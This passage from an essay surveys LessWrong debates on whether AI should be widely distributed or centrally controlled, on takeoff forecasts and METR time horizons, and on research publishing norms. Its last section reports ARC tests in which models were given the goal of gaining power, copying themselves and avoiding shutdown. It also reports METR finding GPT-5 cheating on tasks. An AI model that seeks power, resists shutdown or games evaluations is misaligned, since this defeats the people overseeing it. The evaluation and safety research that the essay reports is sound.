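But if some people want a dictator, it may not help much for everyone else to abstain. Viliam pointed out that people were already trying to turn GPT into an agent by calling it in a loop and telling it to plan for its later calls, and said someone would succeed unless others prevented it. Viliam was right about agents, which AI companies now sell. To Viliam, the essay was like advising people not to press a button that will change the world, while more and more people get access to the button. Viliam also noted that an AI whose only job was to stop murder and torture would still need more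 power than the people who wanted to commit them.

gilch thought the greater danger was having no ruler. Without coordination as strong as a ruler could impose, humanity would fall to "Moloch", LessWrong's name for competition that ruins the competitors, or to "the next Black Marble", an invention that destroys civilisation once somebody makes it. The gears to ascension granted that this might happen if life on Earth could not coordinate well enough. But they saw no way for plans that centralise power first to give durable guarantees to "the people at the edges". They hoped for an AI that would provide such guarantees without ruling, for example by "offering a copy of itself to everyone", being "strongly auditable", and letting people link up in mesh networks whose members support each other against destructive competition.

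### Could everyone safely have a copy?

The gears to ascension specify only that everyone would receive the AI. They mention auditability, but not who would inspect what or what would happen after a failed audit. They don't explain how the networks would make decisions or deal with a member who attacks. They also don't say whether a copy must obey its owner, which greatly affects how dangerous the arrangement would be.

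In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd argued that obedient AIs could lead to disaster even if alignment works. He expects them to become able to improve themselves and run their own factories. Unless someone stops their spread, more and more people will control one, until somebody orders theirs to hide, build up its intelligence and weapons, and strike first. Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and only one round, so players may never face the retaliation that sustains cooperation in repeated games. The most vicious owners have an advantage because decent people hesitate to give such orders.

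Some readers objected that defenders' resources would grow exponentially too, and that peaceful owners would outnumber attackers. Herd answered that the worst actors would start first, and that it is easier to release a lot of energy than to build something that can withstand it. An AI with its own factories also wouldn't need allies. Another reader expected superhuman advisers to warn their owners if fighting was likely to end badly for most of them, but a single owner who ignores the warning may be enough to start the fighting. Herd did think a handful of AIs under different governments might coexist for a time.

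If 8 billion people have a copy and one in a million tries to cause a catastrophe, the defence would have to stop 8,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a 99% chance of stopping them all requires each to have at most about a 1 in 800,000 chance of success. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because a defence that stops one attack often stops others like it, and a single weakness could let many through. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, note that defenders must secure many vulnerabilities while attackers need only one success. They propose separate defences for computer systems, biological threats and physical infrastructure. Vladimir Nesov suggested in the Palladium thread that continually updated digital backups of people would change what war and murder mean. Backups would make a successful attack less harmful, though attackers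 could target them too.

*Multipolar civilisation depends on maintaining an attacker's…* argues that decentralised power could be stable if defence had the advantage and attacking was against each actor's interest. It draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that the risk of an arms race also depends on whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. General-purpose AI makes them hard to tell apart, because the same copy can look for a security flaw in order to repair it or exploit it. Audits could help if they revealed what people were using their copies for, but then they would start to resemble surveillance. Handing out copies is also hard to undo, so somebody would have to hold them back until the defences were ready, and would have a monopoly in the meantime.

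The copies might instead refuse harmful orders. The gears to ascension seem to lean this way, since they want an AI "structurally inclined" to find ways of guaranteeing people's agency. Herd's argument would then be much weaker, because it assumes the copies obey. But a commenter on Herd's post pointed out that people can easily modify an open model with good values into one that merely obeys. Another doubted that any lock built into the hardware would hold, and thought the only robust solution was to keep both model and hardware out of bad actors' reach. In that case, people could use somebody else's AI but wouldn't have their own copy.

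Viliam had raised a similar problem with Perry's diary. A therapist chatbot sponsored by Microsoft might tell its users that Linux is a waste of time and report their weaknesses to the company. The trend in hardware makes this harder to avoid. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AIs are getting bigger and moving into larger data centres, and asks whether the AI or the company that owns the data centre will rule.

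### The case for concentrated control

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026) goes further and argues that a superintelligence controlled by one person or a small group might be the least bad practical option. Herd welcomes wide access to AI that poses no existential threat, but compares more powerful AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". To stop that from happening anywhere, someone would have to monitor computers and factories in great detail, which would give them the concentrated power that distributing AI is meant to prevent. Giving most people a weaker AI and a few guardians a stronger one wouldn't solve the problem either, because the guardians could probably overpower everyone else.

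Herd also thinks that secure power would make most people better. In Herd's view, much of the suffering under past rulers came from greed, incompetence and competition with rivals, and a loyal superintelligence would remove most of these causes. A basically decent ruler would improve over decades or centuries of safety and honest advice. Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90% to 99%, but stresses how uncertain this is. Herd would still prefer to slow or pause AI development if that were possible.

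One critic replied that Herd's historical examples show powerful people doing great harm for small gains, which is what evil ordinarily looks like. Herd answered that such a ruler would not need to profit. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI…* (2026) is a debate between Herd and the user cousin_it about AI that obeys only a few people. A critic there doubted that most rulers would think to ask their AI to help them become better people. The critic thought Herd was assuming a small, constant chance each day that the ruler would ask. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the ruler would have a 97% chance of asking within ten years. If the daily chance halved every year as the ruler's habits set, the chance of ever asking would be only about 52%.

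Herd's estimate also assumes that the superintelligence is loyal and the ruler is secure. The gears to ascension's objection to mako yass was about failed attempts to build a benevolent ruler, and concentrating power makes such a failure harder to survive. Even by Herd's figures, the risk of a very bad outcome is 1% to 10%, which is a lot to accept when the whole future is at stake.

Herd describes a form of distributed control that might work. Many parties would run the monitoring together, using encryption to divide trust among them, and publicly verifiable AIs would answer questions about security threats while keeping other information private. This is the closest the debate comes to specifying the auditable AI and mutual support networks that the gears to ascension named in 2023. The system would still involve watching everybody, and the participants would need enough combined force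 to stop any attacker they found.

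## How soon do they expect AI to surpass people, and what do they ask of labs and researchers?

Audits, mesh networks and shared monitoring would take time to build, and the gears to ascension doubt that people have much time. They gave their forecasts in the comments on a LessWrong post of 29 January 2024, *Why I take short timelines seriously* (NicholasKees, 2024). "Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach or pass human ability. In the post, NicholasKees described dropping plans for an academic career after seeing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. NicholasKees refused to give a number for timelines, but was baffled by people who felt sure that nothing dramatic would happen this decade.

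A reply names the gears to ascension as the writer of one long comment, and the later comments explaining it are presumably theirs too. They thought anyone who had looked properly at deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could have predicted its success. They wrote that people still betting against it in 2016 ought to be embarrassed, and that those who continued to do so had learned nothing from recent history.

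### Strong and weak takeoff

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The gears to ascension use the word for two different outcomes. In a strong takeoff, AIs become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans within a few development cycles, and in under five years they can outmanoeuvre any human at anything. In a weak takeoff, AIs roughly match people, then exceed them much as some people exceed others. They eventually become drastically stronger, but gradually, without a sudden insight that gives them the advantage.

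They compared minds to JPEG images of the universe, which lose more detail at lower quality settings. If human minds are at 10% quality, a weak takeoff might produce a mind at 70%, a much sharper picture that someone used to the blurred version could still recognize. They think Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a machine closer to 99.999%, and people would have no hope of understanding what that machine was doing.

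The comparison is about understanding, not safety. A chess player can follow every move of a slightly better opponent and still lose most games. The gears to ascension seems to agree, since they called a guarantee of weak takeoff "little comfort".

Another commenter pointed out that people who predict a "slow" takeoff often expect only one to three years between roughly human-level AI and something godlike, if developers go as fast as possible. By the definition above, that is a strong takeoff. The gears to ascension answered that they cared less about speed than about whether intelligence has a "going critical"-type threshold, as a nuclear reaction does. Without one, ever larger AIs would only get a little more out of the same data. This distinction is clearer, but it changes the definition. One commenter could easily imagine growth that passes such a threshold and then takes 20 years, which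 would be a strong takeoff under the new definition but too slow to count as one under the earlier definition.

### The forecasts

In every scenario they could see, AI would by about 2030 be "a training run away" from exceeding people in every capability, though nobody might have done that run yet. They expected AI to beat people unequivocally at nearly everything within ten years, by early 2034, and would have been surprised if it took that long. Neither forecast depends on a strong takeoff, because AI could pass people at everything and then improve only slowly.

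They gave an 80% probability that strong takeoff is *possible*. Their probability that it will happen must be lower, unless they think it is certain to happen if it is possible. Elsewhere in the thread they wrote that a singularity, their other name for strong takeoff, probably does happen. These remarks imply an estimate between 50% and 80%. The commenter who could imagine a 20-year takeoff was more confident of a singularity, and put the chance of there not being one at about 10%.

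That commenter also suggested that without a singularity, the present might not be the "hinge of history", a period with unusual influence over the long-run future, and current work might matter less. The gears to ascension replied that a successor species could still wipe people out in a war, or help them wipe each other out, and called avoiding death "always-a-hinge-of-history". This fits their wider view that conflict between beings is the main problem, and it is a good reason to work on safety whatever kind of takeoff comes. But if every period is a hinge, the reply does not show that work done now matters more than work done later.

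### Why gains might level off

By early 2024, they thought the limits on AI were "pretty much just training data". A model can learn only a limited amount from flawed or incomplete records, and beyond some point more computing power would bring ever smaller improvements. They mentioned logarithmic returns, under which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of ability. Individual technologies also tend to follow an S-shaped curve, growing rapidly and then flattening near a ceiling. Early on, a curve with a low ceiling looks almost the same as one with a high ceiling, so it is hard to predict from past progress where growth will stop.

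They leaned the other way because of work like phi-2, a small language model that Microsoft released in December 2023. The company trained it partly on text that other models had written for the purpose, and it matched some much larger models. The gears to ascension did not explain the inference, but presumably they meant that AI can help produce better data, which improves the next AI. They acknowledged that phi-2 might show only that the curve had not flattened yet.

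One commenter under *Why I take short timelines seriously* thought the data problem was worse than the gears to ascension supposed. In the commenter's example, developers train an AI to design airliners in a simulator that models every bolt. The AI becomes better at this than any human team, because no team can keep track of millions of parts. But the simulator is slightly wrong about how metal wears and what pilots can notice, so the real aircraft crash. Better simulators would help, but the AI would learn only enough to master each one, and might never get an aircraft right on the first attempt. The gears to ascension agreed that this was a reasonable explanation of why very high-quality data matters.

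The commenter also disputed the 80% figure, arguing that human knowledge is full of studies that later reviews overturn, and that the uncertain facts in medicine could combine into hundreds of millions of possibilities. A superintelligence reasoning from such records might do barely better than people. The remedy would be to have billions of robots repeat every experiment humans have ever done. Amazon had added 750,000 robots in two years, more than in all earlier years combined, and the commenter estimated that the trend would reach a billion in 22 years.

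The arithmetic is correct if the number doubles every two years, since 750,000 would pass a billion after 11 doublings, or 22 years. If the number doubled every year, the wait would be 11 years. More importantly, an AI does not need to redo all of science to surpass people, who work from the same unreliable literature. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check an answer, so an AI can generate and test its own practice material without robots. The argument is stronger for medicine and engineering, where many questions require physical experiments.

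Someone else replied that AIs need not be smarter than human researchers to cause rapid change. AIs that were equally capable but 100 times faster could massively expand the hardware supply within years, resulting in "minds the size of cities". On this view, a weak takeoff is likely only if the first capable AIs are slow and near-future hardware can't speed them up.

Factories and experiments would not speed up as much as thought, though. If a five-year hardware project consists of four years of thinking and one year of waiting for physical results, thinking 100 times faster cuts the total to just over one year. That still supports the claim about "within years", but the project goes only about five times faster, and further gains would have to come from shortening the wait.

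A different objection was that current methods might be able to do everything in principle but be so inefficient that they need ten more years of computing power or better algorithms. Another commenter doubted that they were so inefficient, citing EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games well from about two hours of play per game.

Some readers also worried about reliability. A car that drives perfectly 99% of the time and crashes fatally the other 1% does not drive well, and a software engineer with similar lapses would be stressful to supervise. Employers might therefore keep AI out of important work. One person replied that an AI doesn't have to meet anyone's hiring standards if it can employ itself. But even an AI working for itself must produce more than it destroys. A robot that fails on one job in 100 doesn't do that if each failure destroys more value than the other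 99 jobs create. Another answer was to start where mistakes do little damage, in mines, warehouses or closed shops with no people inside. The commenter who suggested this estimated that scaling up systems that already existed could automate 25% to 50% of the world economy.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The near-term forecasts have held up well so far, though neither deadline has arrived. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, reported that these horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post took this pace as a sign that AI with general human-level ability might be about three years away, which is close to the gears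 to ascension's date of 2030. It also expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power.

Such a slowdown would roughly double the time a model that can do eight-hour tasks would need to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. At tenfold growth a year it would take about two years and five months, and at threefold growth about five years. Even the slower pace counts somewhat against the objection that deep learning needs ten more years to become efficient. In late 2026 METR still said that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. But completing half of all year-long tasks would not resolve the worry about reliability, and METR's tasks are mostly in software, where good training data are easiest to make.

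It is harder to say which kind of takeoff is under way. Some months after the original comment, the gears to ascension added a note that the world was already some way into a weak takeoff. They had said a weak takeoff would look like steady improvement, but the early part of a strong takeoff might look the same. A strong takeoff would probably need AI to speed up its own improvement, and even that feedback could run into diminishing returns. The evidence favours their expectation that AI would surpass people soon, but it is a much weaker guide to how far beyond people AI will go.

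### Publishing and contracts

If so little time is left, what researchers publish matters more. On their profile, which had the display name Lauren (often wrong) in October 2025, the gears to ascension asks people to publish fewer ideas about "how to do anything useful with current AI". This covers ideas that add capability and ideas that add "weak alignment". They do not define that term there, but it presumably means getting a model to do what its operator wants without settling whether that harms anyone else. They make an exception for insights that help enough with misalignment between beings, and they apply the rule to themselves too.

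Including weak alignment is unusual, since most safety researchers would count a more obedient model as progress. The reasoning seems to be that customers and armies also pay for obedience. Suppose someone publishes a method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably, and two rival companies adopt it. Neither gains on the other, but both can sell more, spend more on their next model and hand more work to AI. The companies, and the states behind them, continue their conflict with better tools. Safety researchers similarly helped develop training on human feedback, which later made chatbots into successful products.

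The more progress depends on better methods, and not just more computing power, the more useful a published method is to a competitor. But researchers outside the big companies depend on published work to learn which safety methods exist and to find their faults, and the request would make this harder. If only cautious researchers stopped publishing, companies would still have their own discoveries, and outsiders would know less about how to make the resulting models safe. The rule is also hard to follow, because an author must judge whether an idea "reliably" helps before others have seen and criticised it. According to the same profile, researchers need to communicate more. Private discussion could partly reconcile the two aims, but it favours people who already have the right contacts.

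A narrower rule would hold back methods that mainly add capability but allow safety methods and measurements of risk. It would disadvantage outsiders much less, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks weak alignment itself makes competition worse.

Their request about contracts is easier to defend. They urge people not to sign agreements that prevent them from sharing criticism, and to post a notice about any secrecy obligations, as they do in their own profile. They got the idea from another user, ErickBall. Their notice says they have signed no contract whose existence they must hide. Some agreements forbid signatories to mention them, and a person bound by one can't announce it but can leave out such a notice. The omission becomes more informative as more people post notices, though it is never conclusive because many people won't bother. Refusing to sign is also riskier for an employee,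 who may lose a job or money, than for an independent commenter.

### The evaluation they called shallow

They used this freedom to criticise in 2023, over tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team wanted to know whether a model could gain resources and copy itself to new servers without human help. The team told the model that it was running on a cloud server, gave it commands for browsing and running code, and set it the added goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. The model wrote plans, and a researcher then took it through the steps, running its commands and reporting the results. For harmful steps such as phishing, the targets were volunteers or staff playing a part. The models failed to replicate on their own.

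Commenting on the team's account of this work, the gears to ascension asked "why, mechanistically, were these evaluations so shallow?", which began an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo about jailbreaks. They complained that the tests checked only whether the model was trying to destroy the world on its own, and passed on a friend's remark that a small group of sincere testers is no match for the internet. Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI already knew this. The complaint received 2 karma and an agreement score of −8.

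The gears to ascension partly misdescribed the tests. The team had given the model a dangerous goal to check whether it could achieve it, regardless of what it would have tried on its own. The gears to ascension correctly said that users would find tricks the testers had missed, but Kokotajlo's answer is not very reassuring, because users can find a fault only after the company has released the model. The tests had more serious gaps than the one The gears to ascension named. The team had not fine-tuned the models, which might have brought out more abilities, and OpenAI released a later version of GPT-4 that was better at solving problems than the one the team had tested.

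Outside evaluators have since gained much more access. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating, and OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). By late 2026 METR was studying companies as well as models. Among other work, it independently assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and briefly investigated how AI agents had behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.
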